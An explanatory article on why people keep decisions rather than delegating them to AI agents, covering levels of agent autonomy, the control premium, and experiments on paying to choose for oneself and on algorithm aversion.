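# The preference for keeping control when people delegate tasks to AI

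## What it means to keep a decision or hand it over

People often prefer to make a decision themselves even when another person or a machine would probably make it better. Psychologists have studied this wish for control since the 1970s, and economists later began to measure what people give up for it. The choice between keeping a decision and handing it over has become an everyday one with AI agents, which don't just give advice but also act for a person, for example by making bookings, buying things or changing files. Anyone who uses an agent must choose how much of a decision to hand over, and two people can keep the same amount for different reasons.

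A traveller who wants a flight for a long weekend can search and buy the ticket herself, with or without an AI system's suggestions. She can also have an AI agent fill in the booking and stop before the payment. A reporter tried this for Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI turns searches to sales*, using Comet, a Perplexity web browser with a built-in AI agent. On the Southwest Airlines website, the agent selected the requested flight and a fare class and filled in the reporter's details. It then paused for confirmation, as the reporter had asked, before paying with the card on file. Or the traveller can leave the whole purchase to an agent. OODA Loop's *What Is Agentic A.I* describes a version in which she sets her dates and a price range and hands over her card details, and the agent monitors fares and books for her.

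### Degrees of delegation

Engineers were already studying partial delegation in the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined remotely controlled underwater vehicles, particularly semi-autonomous ones, which the operator supervises more than steers. It introduced a ten-level scale of automation, from full human control to full machine autonomy.

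In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) asked which functions of a system to automate and how far to automate each one. Booking a trip, for example, involves finding flights, comparing them, choosing one and paying. A traveller can hand over all of the finding and keep all of the choosing. They also warned that automation changes what the human does rather than just replacing it. Someone who only approves bookings is checking instead of searching, which calls for different skills.

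The idea of levels is still in use. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces a line from the undersea scale through the levels of driving automation to a set of five levels for AI agents. Those five come from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who name each level after the role left to the user:

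- An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any point.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when a risky step needs a yes.
- An observer can watch.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement. They treat this as a choice separate from how capable the agent is. A weak agent that runs calculations unattended in the background has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action. In their example, the same model, with the same tools, is asked for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI, and only its level of autonomy changes. In the operator version, the user opens a search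 engine and the agent suggests queries. In the collaborator version, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and keeps the data analysis for herself. In the consultant version, she can pause the agent and ask for changes but may have no way to take over the work.

Three arrangements are enough for examining why people hold on to decisions: the machine advises and the person acts, the machine acts after the person approves, or the machine acts alone. Some products now offer nearly the same options. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the coding agent Claude Code, whose user can pick a mode that plans, one that asks before each edit, or one that edits automatically. In a less familiar arrangement, which Zhu and colleagues call a coach, the person proposes an action and the machine criticises it before anything happens. Here it counts as advice because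 the person still takes the action.

A single product can mix the arrangements within one task. AARP describes ChatGPT's agent mode as working through a job by itself but asking for permission before actions with real consequences, such as making a purchase or sending an email. How much a person has delegated is therefore better judged for each action than for the product as a whole.

National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* criticises the idea of a ladder of automation levels for assuming that every gain in automation is a loss of user control. Automated parking is a counterexample, since drivers can decide whether to use it. The traveller who lets an agent book alone, but only on a Friday evening and only below £120, has automated nearly everything and arguably still controls what she cares about. The objection seems right about control in general, but the three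 arrangements describe only who takes the final step, which is often what people are reluctant to give up.

### What a refusal costs

Whether keeping a decision leaves a person worse off depends on what the delegate, the human or machine that would take it over, would have done. The usual measure is expected payoff, which is the sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. It equals the average a person would earn if she faced the same choice many times.

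In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) have participants choose between two shapes on a screen, either by guessing or by paying a delegate to pick for them. The right shape wins £10 and the wrong one wins nothing. A participant who guesses is right half the time, so her expected payoff is 0.5 × £10 = £5. She knows the delegate's success rate and fee. In the paper's example, a delegate that is right 90% of the time and charges £5 gives her an expected payoff of £9 − £5 = £4, so she does better to guess.

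Now suppose, with invented figures, that the delegate is free and that she hands over the choice only when its expected payoff is at least £6.50, which means a success rate of 65%. She turns down one delegate that is right 55% of the time and another that is right 60% of the time. Both refusals are under-delegation, because she keeps a decision when handing it over would have given her a higher expected payoff. On average, refusing costs her 50p with the first delegate and £1 with the second.

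The point at which she is as likely to delegate as not, here £6.50, is her indifference point. It lies £1.50 above the £5 that her own guesses are worth. It would be hasty to call the whole £1.50 a taste for control, because she may have the wrong idea of how good she is. Suppose she believes she is right 60% of the time. By her own estimate her guesses are then worth £6, and the gap splits in two:

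£6.50 − £5.00 = (£6.00 − £5.00) + (£6.50 − £6.00)

The first bracket, £1, is overconfidence. The second, 50p, is the control premium, the expected payoff she gives up to decide for herself, given what she believes about her own ability. When she turns down a delegate worth £5.80, she mistakenly believes she will earn more by deciding herself. She also turns down a delegate worth £6.30, even though she expects to earn less by keeping the choice.

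A fixed prize also keeps people's attitudes to risk from affecting the comparison, as Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) note about their own design in *The Control Premium*. If the delegate had offered a certain £6.50, some people might have accepted just to avoid the gamble, while others might have declined because they enjoy gambling. When both options pay either £10 or nothing, the higher chance of winning is better whatever a person's attitude to risk.

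The 50p is what remains after subtracting her belief about herself, which removes only the effect of overconfidence. She may also doubt that the delegate is right as often as its record suggests, dislike having a computer program choose for her, or expect to feel worse about a loss that somebody else caused. The 50p includes the effects of these too, unless the experimenter finds a way to remove them. People also usually know less about another person's chances than about their own, so a dislike of vague odds could lead them to rely on themselves. Owens and colleagues accept that this dislike may be part of the control premium, and do not treat it as contamination.

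The remainder can also be negative. A person who finds choosing tiresome may hand the decision to a delegate that does slightly worse than she would, accepting a small loss of money to avoid having to choose.

### Why she might refuse

The traveller who declined to let the agent book alone may simply like choosing. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) uses holiday planning as one example. Planning can be part of the fun, and even a very good ready-made itinerary leaves that out. The intrinsic value of choice is the value a person places on making a decision herself, apart from any better result it brings. A related motive is learning, since someone may accept a few bad bookings now because she wants to become good at booking.

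Or she may be willing to delegate, but not to a machine. If she would let a human travel agent do the same job no better, her refusal is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment over a machine's when the machine's is at least as good. The reverse pattern is algorithm appreciation. Sunstein and Gaffe distinguish two comparisons. A desire for agency matters when people choose between deciding for themselves and relying on an algorithm. Moral unease about machines can also arise when the alternative is another person, as when people object to an algorithm that decides on bail. Many everyday refusals mix the two, since a traveller who turns down the AI agent usually books the flight herself instead of calling a travel agent.

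The illusion of control, the belief that one influences an outcome more than one does, would produce the same behaviour. For example, a traveller who checks a fare every morning may come to feel that her checking lowers it. Owens and colleagues stress that this illusion is a mistaken belief, whereas the control premium is a preference. In the £10 example, the illusion would show up in the £1, as one possible source of the person's overconfidence.

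Responsibility for the result can lead people to keep a decision or hand it over. Suppose someone books a hotel for four friends and it turns out to be next to a building site. She may expect them to blame her whether she chose it herself or let an AI choose, and prefer to be blamed for a choice she actually made. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that some people like to own their decisions even when things go badly. Others would hand over a choice to avoid the responsibility.

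Finally, she may be right to refuse. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that a delegate may know less than she does, misunderstand what she wants, have biases of its own or serve someone else's interests. OpenAI's Operator, an early AI agent, spent $31 on a dozen eggs, in an incident that the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler made public and AARP recounts. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but if this agent would leave her worse off on this task, keeping the decision is not under-delegation, however good agents are in general. An observer who scores the booking by price alone can easily miss this, because the cheap flight may land at an airport two hours from her sister's house and the agent may not know about the sister.

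### Which refusals are mistakes

Suppose two travellers lose the same amount of money by searching for fares themselves. The one who enjoys the search gets an enjoyable evening in return, but the one who overestimates her skill gets nothing she would still want if she knew the facts. Owens and colleagues make roughly this distinction, holding that losses from wrong beliefs plainly make people worse off, while it is unclear whether losses from a preference for control do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein goes further in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025). He suggests that people who refuse a better algorithm may not be making a mistake if they find deciding fun, want to learn from it, or want the responsibility.

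It is harder to judge whether distrust of machines is reasonable. Sunstein and Gaffe argue that this depends on who performs better. Aversion to algorithms looks like a serious mistake where algorithms generally do better, and like good sense where people do. Where nobody knows which is better, it could be either. Even when the general record is clear, it does not settle what would happen in a particular case.

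The right response to someone's reluctance to delegate also depends on the reason for it. Evidence of the agent's track record should help someone who underrates machines, and evidence of her own record should help someone who overrates herself. Neither addresses a worry about who takes the blame, which might call for a different division of responsibility. Someone who simply likes to choose isn't making a mistake, although Sunstein and Gaffe think she too might delegate if she saw that the alternative was much better. She may be willing to give up £20 for her evening of browsing, but not £200.

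The distinction between a taste for control and an error in judgment is not entirely clear. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues speculate that people may value choice for its own sake partly because the things they pick for themselves have usually suited them better. On that account, the preference is a rule of thumb that usually works but leads to worse outcomes when a delegate would choose better. A person who follows this rule may experience it simply as liking to make up her own mind.

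All of these travellers click the same button, so their refusal alone doesn't show why they refused. Sunstein and Gaffe concede that even a pure wish to choose is hard to distinguish in practice from a wish to learn or to take responsibility. Researchers have to test one reason at a time, by replacing the machine with a human, asking people how good they think they are, or making someone else answer for the result. The most direct test is to put a price on making the choice oneself and see who still pays.

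## How much people will pay to choose for themselves

People who pay to keep a decision usually also expect a better result from making it themselves. This makes the intrinsic value of choice hard to measure, because in ordinary life people rarely face a choice that offers no better result. A woman who earns less from her own company than she would as an employee may love making the decisions, or she may think the company will one day be worth a fortune. Surveys don't separate the two motives either. Freundt, Herz and Kopp point out in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026) that people who rate control as important are probably thinking partly of the results it brings.

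Economists have often estimated the taste for control by taking what people will pay to choose for themselves and subtracting the part their beliefs explain. But the remainder also includes any error in measuring those beliefs. If a participant tells the experimenter that she has a 60% chance of being right but privately thinks it is 65%, the five-point difference looks like a taste for control. Four experiments published between 2014 and 2026 dealt with these other explanations in different ways.

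### Allowing for overconfidence

Owens and colleagues tested how often people bet on themselves when they think someone else is more likely to succeed. Each participant would take a quiz of logic and reasoning questions, and an anonymous partner would take a different one. Beforehand, the participant saw each question from both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that the person assigned it would answer correctly. She then made a series of choices between two bets. One paid $20 if she later correctly answered a particular question from her quiz, and the other paid $20 if her partner correctly answered a particular question from his. When choosing, she could see only her earlier estimates, not the questions.

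The computer drew the questions for the bets at random, so people with accurate beliefs would have bet on themselves about half the time. Based on their own estimates, participants would have done so 56.4% of the time, which suggests some overconfidence, but they actually bet on themselves in 64.9% of their choices. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

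A 2012 working paper by Owens and colleagues had reported a smaller gap, 59.9% against 56.3%. Most of it arose in close calls. When the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, although their estimates implied 53.8%. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, participants almost always took the better bet. This is roughly how people would act if they valued control, but not a great deal. Of the 69 participants whose choices fitted a steady price for control, 45 gave no clear sign of paying anything, 18 paid to bet on themselves and 6 paid to avoid it.

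To test whether a dislike of vague odds explained this, the researchers gave some participants more information, including the partner's estimate of his own chances, his score on a practice quiz and the share of earlier participants who answered the question correctly. Across all choices, the excess of bets on oneself fell from 4.4 percentage points to 0.4 with the fullest information. But the average price per person did not fall, and the researchers traced the discrepancy to a few participants who repeatedly bet on their partners. Each group had only 26 to 33 people, so it is hard to be confident about whether vague odds were the cause.

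The experiment may understate the control premium. To reward honest estimates, the researchers sometimes let a participant's own quiz answer decide whether she won $20 and sometimes gave her a lottery instead. The higher she estimated her chances of being right, the more likely her own answer was to count. Someone who liked relying on herself therefore had a reason to overstate her chances, and her preference for control would then look like overconfidence. But some of the 8% to 15% could also be pride, because a participant who bets on her partner is staking money on his skill instead of hers, not letting him decide anything for her.

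### Allowing for risk and doubts about the delegate

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) avoided asking people what they expect of a delegate. In their experiment, two players share a project. One player, called the principal, starts with the right to decide and can hand it to the other. Whoever holds that right picks one of two versions of the project, chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, and bears the cost of that effort. The effort level is also the percentage chance that the project succeeds.

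The principal names the lowest effort at which she would let the delegate decide, without knowing what effort he has chosen. If his effort is at least that high, he gets the decision. The right answer doesn't depend on what she expects him to do, because it is the effort at which keeping the decision and handing it over are equally good to her.

In one of the ten rounds, success pays the principal 220 points under the version she prefers and 190 under the version the delegate prefers, and failure pays 100 under either. An effort of E costs E²/100 points. If she keeps the decision, the best she can do on average is to choose an effort of 60, which costs 36 points:

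100 + 0.60 × 120 − 36 = 136

If she delegates, she can expect the delegate to choose his own preferred version, but he pays for the effort. An effort of 40 on his part then gives her the same average:

100 + 0.40 × 90 = 136

A principal who cares only about average earnings therefore sets the minimum effort she will accept at 40. If she set it at 50, she would turn down a delegate with an effort of 49, who would bring her about 144 points, and keep a project worth 136.

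She might have another reason for doing that, such as a dislike of risk or some feeling about what the other player earns. The second half of the experiment deals with this. Each round had produced two gambles, the one the principal would face if she kept the decision and the one she would face with a delegate who only just met her minimum. Bartling and colleagues later showed her all 20 gambles again in random order, without mentioning the game, and asked for the smallest certain sum she would accept in place of each. Her attitudes to risk and to the other player's earnings affect these prices just as they affected her choices in the game. What has gone is the decision itself. For a principal who named her true point of indifference, the following holds:

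value of the gamble she controls + intrinsic value of deciding = value of the gamble she leaves to the delegate

On average, principals put a 16.7% higher price on the gambles that came from delegating than on the gambles they controlled, though in the game they had treated the first as no better than the second. Of the 69 principals, 83% placed a positive value on deciding for themselves and 16% a negative one. The average value was positive in all ten rounds and roughly doubled when the researchers doubled every payoff, so people weren't just paying a small fixed sum to stay in charge.

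Bartling and colleagues also found evidence against three other explanations. Giving up the decision might feel like a loss, since the principal holds it at the start, but people who were more averse to losses in a separate set of gambles did not value the decision more. An illusion of control did not explain the result either, since 91% of principals would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves. The third explanation is retaliation. A principal keeps the decision only when the delegate has chosen too little effort, and she might punish him by making little effort herself, which would make the gamble she controls look poor. The difference in prices should then be largest where she had set a very low minimum and he had missed even that, but it was largest where she had set a high minimum.

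Principals valued the decision more when the two players' interests were closely aligned, which would be odd if people kept decisions because they enjoy power over others. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in France and Japan and added versions in which a simple computer program made the delegate's decisions. They found that keeping the decision had a positive value in both countries. Only self-reliance, the wish to carry out one's own decision, had a significant effect; power over the other player and independence from him did not.

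The weakness of this method is that the game is complicated. The estimate depends on participants naming their true point of indifference, and it can't distinguish a confused principal who sets a high minimum to be safe from one who values making the decision. Bartling and colleagues made participants pass a comprehension test and let them revise their choices after seeing the resulting gambles. Participants also adjusted their minimums when the payoffs changed, by about three-quarters as much as a simple calculation of earnings predicts. That makes widespread confusion unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a modest bias.

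### When the delegate is an algorithm

In the shape-guessing experiment of Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the delegates were computer algorithms, and the participants knew this. The task was also much simpler. Fifty people first made 120 guesses by themselves. In half of these a correct guess won £10, and in the other half a wrong guess lost £10. The researchers told them to look for any rules that made some shapes better than others, although no such rules existed.

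In another 120 rounds, participants could also delegate, with a new delegate on offer each time. Delegating was the better option in half of the rounds, so someone who wanted only to maximise earnings would have delegated 50% of the time. At the end, participants estimated how often their own guesses were right. The average estimate, 56.7%, was slightly overconfident, so the researchers also recalculated everything as if each person's estimate were true.

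| | Rounds with gains | Rounds with losses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices delegated | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| Kept the choice when delegating was better | 47.3% | 48.1% |
| Delegated when keeping the choice was better | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Kept the choice when delegating was better, by the participant's own estimate | 44.1% | 42.3% |
| Delegated when keeping the choice was better, by the participant's own estimate | 8.7% | 7.9% |
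| Average premium before correcting for overconfidence | £3.15 | £4.18 |
| Average premium after correcting for overconfidence | £2.50 | £3.53 |

The overwhelming majority of errors were refusals to delegate when delegating would have paid more, and overconfidence explains little of this. People delegated about ten times as often when it paid as when it didn't, but they wanted a much better delegate than they needed to come out ahead. In the rounds with gains, they were on average indifferent between delegating and choosing for themselves when the delegate was worth £8.15, although guessing was worth only £5. The average participant lost less than this £3.15 premium, about 71p a round, because many of the delegates on offer were either so good that she accepted them or so bad that she was right to refuse.

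Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found no significant difference between gains and losses on any of their measures. If people feared regretting a bad choice, they should have been more willing to let somebody else make it when they stood to lose money.

They also argue that participants knew what they were doing. When asked how often they had made the right decision about delegating, participants gave an average answer very close to the truth. That doesn't quite show that they knowingly paid for control. Individual participants' answers were only modestly correlated with their actual records (0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains, the latter just short of statistical significance). Someone can also know that she decides correctly about three times in four without realising that nearly all her mistakes are refusals of good delegates.

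The £2.50 premium is half of what guessing was worth and far above the other estimates, but some of it may not reflect a preference for control. Guessing was free and most delegates charged a fee, so a dislike of fees would look like one. Participants who had spent 120 rounds looking for a rule and found none also had some reason to doubt that an algorithm could be right 90% of the time. With no human delegates for comparison, the researchers couldn't tell reluctance to give up control from distrust of machines.

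### Removing the better result altogether

These three experiments estimate what a person expects to gain by keeping a decision and then subtract it. Freundt and colleagues instead set up a choice in which the person has nothing to gain by choosing well.

The first step is to find two gambles that a person likes equally. Gamble A always offers a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600. Gamble B offers a 50% chance of 600 points and a 50% chance of a larger prize, X. The participant chooses between A and B ten times while a computer program changes X. The program tends to raise X if she picks A and lower it if she picks B, closing in on the value that makes her indifferent. Someone who cares only about the average payoff would be indifferent when X is 2,100, because both gambles are then worth 1,350 points. A more cautious person might need an X of 2,400 to like B as much as A,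 because B is riskier. To check her consistency, the program occasionally offers a choice whose answer should be obvious from her earlier ones.

In the second step, she faces A and her matching version of B. Either she picks between them or an anonymous participant picks for her. That participant receives a fixed payment, so he has no stake in the result. She makes ten decisions between "I choose" and "I delegate", each with a different price for choosing. The price can be as high as 600 points or can be negative, in which case she receives a bonus for choosing.

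Normally, the benefit of keeping a choice has two parts. One is the chance to get the option she likes best instead of whatever the delegate would pick. The other is anything she gains or loses from the fact that she is the one choosing, which Freundt and colleagues call d. When she likes both options equally, the first part is zero and the comparison becomes very simple. Write U(A) for the value to her of gamble A, which is also the value of her version of B, and p for the price of choosing:

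value of choosing herself = U(A) + d − p

value of delegating = U(A)

U(A) appears on both sides and cancels out. She should make the choice herself if p is less than d and delegate if p is more, so d is the most she will pay. If she cares only about results, d is zero. She should then refuse to pay even ten points to choose, but agree to choose if she is paid even ten points.

The advantage of this set-up is that beliefs about the delegate don't matter. The delegate may be careless, unpredictable or have strange tastes, but can only give the person delegating one of two things she likes equally. Her overconfidence in her own ability to choose doesn't matter either, because neither option is better for her.

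Freundt and colleagues recruited 1,792 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the 1,422 for whom they could locate a point of indifference. The average price was 67 points, or 5.0% of the expected value of the gamble. Behind this average are three quite different groups:

- 53.8% would pay to choose, on average 14% of the expected value.
- 19.1% would pay nothing either way.
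- 27.1% would pay to have somebody else choose, on average 9% of the expected value.

The median price was 12 points, less than 1% of the expected value. The typical participant was therefore close to indifferent about who chose, and participants who would pay a lot pulled up the average. It would be misleading to say that people in general give up 5% to decide for themselves.

Earlier experiments also found a minority who would pay to avoid choosing. In Zurich, 16% of principals put a negative value on making the decision themselves, and a few quiz-takers paid to bet on their partners. But those people might have delegated out of modesty or confusion. In this experiment, the minority give up money to have a stranger choose between two options they like equally. They may find the choice a nuisance, or they may not want to be the one who picked the losing gamble. The experiment doesn't distinguish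 these reasons.

The results also give little indication of who belongs to which group. Men paid somewhat more than women, and people who described themselves as willing to take risks paid somewhat more than others. Trust in other people made no difference, which is reassuring, since distrustful people should pay more only if they think the delegate could harm them. More surprisingly, the price people paid was unrelated to their scores on standard questionnaires about the desire for control and how much control they feel they have over their lives.

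Freundt and colleagues note that their premium is smaller than those of Owens and colleagues and of Bartling and colleagues, and suggest that this is because they removed more of the other motives. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in many ways, so the gap can't be attributed to method alone. People could bet on their own intelligence in the quiz and had something to run in the project, while those choosing between two equivalent gambles could do neither.

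Even d can reflect things other than the pleasure of choosing. It is the difference between choosing and having someone else choose, so it would be just as large for a person who takes no pleasure in choosing but hates others choosing for her. People might also enjoy winning more when they picked the gamble themselves. And the price applies only to people who are offered the chance to delegate. Someone who would pay to keep a choice after such an offer might have been perfectly happy if another person had made it without asking her.

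### Whether the 5% could be something else

Online, ten points were worth less than a penny, so the average price of 67 points was less than 7p, and people may be careless with such small amounts. Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory in Switzerland, where a point was worth several times as much and students earned about 24 Swiss francs on average. The average price was 43 points, about 3% of the gamble's expected value, and the median was zero. About 46% of the students would pay to choose and 23% would pay to delegate. The averages in the two settings did not differ significantly, though with only about 120 students the experiment could easily have missed a moderate fall. If people had been willing to give up only a few pence, the price in points should have fallen much further. Together with the doubling that Bartling and colleagues found when they doubled the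 payoffs, this suggests that the premium grows with the stakes, at least up to about the price of a lunch. Nobody has shown that people would still give up 5% when the stakes are as large as the value of a house.

All the choices were also between lotteries. Freundt and colleagues used them because they can adjust a prize in small steps until a person is indifferent, which would be difficult with holidays or medical treatments. In principle the method works for anything over which people have clear preferences, but the researchers accept that the taste for choosing may depend heavily on context and that their figure may not apply elsewhere. A choice between gambles leaves out most of what people seem to enjoy about choosing, such as expressing their tastes or learning about the options, and much of the effort. The evidence doesn't show how the premium would change with other kinds of choice,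 but it could well be higher than 5% for planning a holiday, and it could be negative for picking an insurance policy.

A more technical worry is that participants were not indifferent between the gambles. If the program misjudged someone's matching gamble, one option was slightly better for her, and paying to choose would make sense. Freundt and colleagues checked this in several ways. For the 49% of participants who answered most consistently, the estimate of X was off by about 13 points on average. Since gamble B pays X only half the time, an error of that size changes its expected value by about 6 or 7 points, yet these participants would pay 76 points to choose. The researchers calculated that the benefit of getting the better gamble was less than 1% of the gamble's value for this group. It was substantial only for the 4% who answered most erratically.

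Of the 743 participants who ended up choosing for themselves, 49.3% took gamble A and 50.7% took gamble B. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same split would appear if half clearly preferred A and half clearly preferred B. The small size of the leftover benefit among consistent participants is more convincing.

The hardest objection to answer is that participants may have cared about randomising rather than autonomy. Some people like to leave a decision between similar options to chance, and will even pay for it. Delegating to an unknown stranger may have seemed to participants much like tossing a coin. If so, those who paid to delegate may simply like randomising, and those who paid to choose may dislike it. Freundt and colleagues point out that the 27.1% who paid to delegate are close to the 29% who paid to randomise in an earlier experiment by the economists Agranov and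 Ortoleva. Someone who likes to randomise between similar options would also waver a little in the first step, and 34% of the people who did so paid to delegate, compared with 22% of those who never wavered.

The researchers ran the experiment again with an actual coin toss in place of the human delegate. If attitudes to chance explained everything, the average price should have changed little, but it fell from 67 points to 33 among the 195 people analysed. Just under 47% would still pay to choose, 22% would pay nothing either way and 31% would pay to leave it to the coin. About half of the average price therefore seems to depend on another person making the choice.

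The other half is harder to interpret. People may feel that they lose control even to a coin, or they may dislike randomising. Among the most consistent participants, the average price of avoiding the coin was only 15 points, which is not reliably different from zero. The comparison is also imperfect because participants knew the coin's odds but could only guess what the stranger would do. Freundt and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from their data how much of the behaviour comes from a taste for autonomy and how much from attitudes to chance. They answer the objection by pointing to the drop from 67 to 33, which attitudes to chance alone don't readily explain.

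The drop is hard to reconcile with the results from France and Japan, where replacing the human delegate with a program made no significant difference. That program chose an effort level, and a poor choice could cost the principal money, whereas the coin could only pick between two equally good gambles. Neither the program nor the coin resembles an AI agent that people believe is competent, so neither result shows how much people would pay to keep such an agent from choosing for them.

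## Whether people distrust machines or dislike letting go

Participants in the shape-guessing experiment could only choose for themselves or use an algorithm. To separate distrust of machines from a dislike of letting anyone else decide, an experiment must also let participants delegate to a person.

Algorithm aversion concerns the choice between the human and the machine, while the control premium concerns the choice between oneself and a delegate of either kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman knows her own guesses are worth £5. She hands the choice to a human only if he is worth at least £6 to her, and to an algorithm only if it is worth at least £6.50. Her reluctance to use the algorithm then has two parts:

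£6.50 − £5.00 = (£6.00 − £5.00) + (£6.50 − £6.00)

She needs an extra £1 before she will let anyone else decide, and another 50p if the delegate is a machine. An experimenter who offers her only the algorithm will measure the whole £1.50 and may call all of it algorithm aversion. The extra amount for a machine can also be negative. If she required only £5.60 from an algorithm but £6 from a human, she would prefer machines to people as delegates. She would still refuse an algorithm worth £5.50, even though it would earn her more than her own guesses.

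The usual explanations of algorithm aversion also mix the two objections. Sunstein and Gaffe list five main causes:

- a desire for agency
- a negative moral or emotional reaction to judgment by algorithms
- a belief that certain human experts have knowledge that algorithms lack or don't use
- ignorance of why algorithms perform well
- a greater readiness to forgive human errors than algorithmic ones

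Someone who wants agency has the same reason to turn down a human delegate as a machine. The other four causes are about machines, but the belief in human expertise is ambiguous when the expert is the person deciding. Sunstein and Gaffe imagine a cardiologist who has treated heart disease for more than twenty years and finds it deeply unpleasant to admit that an algorithm does better. She might also dislike admitting that a younger colleague does better, in which case her reluctance isn't specific to machines.

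### What happens when people see an algorithm make mistakes

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their opening example, a driver who chooses a slow route will probably dismiss the mistake, but she may stop trusting her satnav if it makes the same one. They ran five studies to test whether people judge algorithms more harshly than they judge humans.

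In the first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each of several real former applicants, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast how well the student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results. Another group saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

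Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 by using their own. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Their own errors were larger than the model's, but seeing those errors did not significantly reduce their willingness to rely on themselves.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants, where the task was to rank US states by number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller online study.

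Some loss of confidence after seeing the model perform was reasonable. In the larger online study, people with no practice expected it to get about 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, when its real accuracy was equivalent to about 6. But the model was still the better choice, because they had also expected a human to get about 17 ranks exactly right, when the true figure was about 2.

Some of the reluctance also had little to do with the model. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. In four of the five studies, that human was the participant herself, so this could be the same preference for betting on oneself that Owens and colleagues found among quiz-takers in close calls. Dietvorst and colleagues found similar evidence in a study of 206 people. They paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easy target,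 and this group was less likely to choose the model than those paid under other rules. The group was no less confident in the model, but it was more confident in its own forecasts.

In the last study, participants could not bet on their own forecasts. Each of the 354 new participants saw exactly what one person in the first study had seen, then bet on either that person or the model. As before, seeing the model's errors made people less likely to choose it. A wish to decide for oneself can't explain a choice between the model and someone else, so this result is algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

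However, these participants were more likely to choose the model than those in the first study, who would have had to give up their own forecasts to do so. Dietvorst and colleagues caution against reading too much into comparisons between separate experiments, but they suggest that algorithm aversion may be stronger among people whose own forecasts the algorithm would replace. If so, their first study measured both a dislike of machines that make mistakes and a reluctance to give up one's own judgment.

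Outside the laboratory, people may also forgive human experts because they have to. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that someone with a new medical problem can't avoid doctors after a misdiagnosis. Participants in these studies were free to drop the human forecaster, so necessity can't fully explain the difference.

### The right to make small changes

If people avoid algorithms because they can't step in when something looks wrong, a limited right to step in should help. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In one task, participants forecast high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and the researchers told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts. Others could make limited changes to the model's forecasts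 if they chose to use them.

| Task | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Maths scores, in a laboratory (288 people) | 32% | 76% if they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles; 73% if they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts freely |
| Airline passengers, online (1,040 people) | 47% | 75% if they could move each forecast by up to 5 ranks; 77% if they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts freely |
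| Maths scores, online (816 people) | 47% | 71% with a limit of 10 percentiles; 71% with a limit of 5; 68% with a limit of 2 |

Cutting the permitted change from ten percentiles to two left the share of participants who chose the model nearly the same, and the small decline could easily be due to chance. Participants also changed the forecasts less than they were allowed to, moving them by an average of 5.0 percentiles when the limit was ten and 1.3 when it was two.

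A change of two percentiles can do little to correct a forecast that is typically off by 17.5. If people had simply doubted the model's accuracy, they should have found the smallest allowance almost useless, but it attracted nearly as many people as the largest. They seem to have wanted a say in the forecast more than the power to correct it. The researchers didn't try limits below two percentiles, so an even smaller allowance may not matter to people.

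Dietvorst and colleagues also studied what happens after people have used the model, in a two-stage study with another 818 participants. In the first stage, some had to accept its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them. Those who couldn't make changes became less satisfied when they learned how accurate the forecasts had been, although their forecasts were, if anything, slightly better. In the second stage, everyone could choose how to proceed. Of the people who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% now relied entirely on the model, compared with 12% of those who had not. Having some control at first seems to have made people more willing to give it up later.

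The adjustments reduced accuracy little, if at all, when the limits were tight. In the second stage, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as the 18.2 of those who used the forecasts unchanged. People who chose to adjust the forecasts as much as they liked were off by 20.3, and those who used only their own judgment by 24.5. People chose their own methods, so differences between the groups may partly explain these gaps. But the airline study is also evidence for limits. Participants who could change half the forecasts by any amount were no more accurate overall than those who could change nothing, even though they chose the model much more often.

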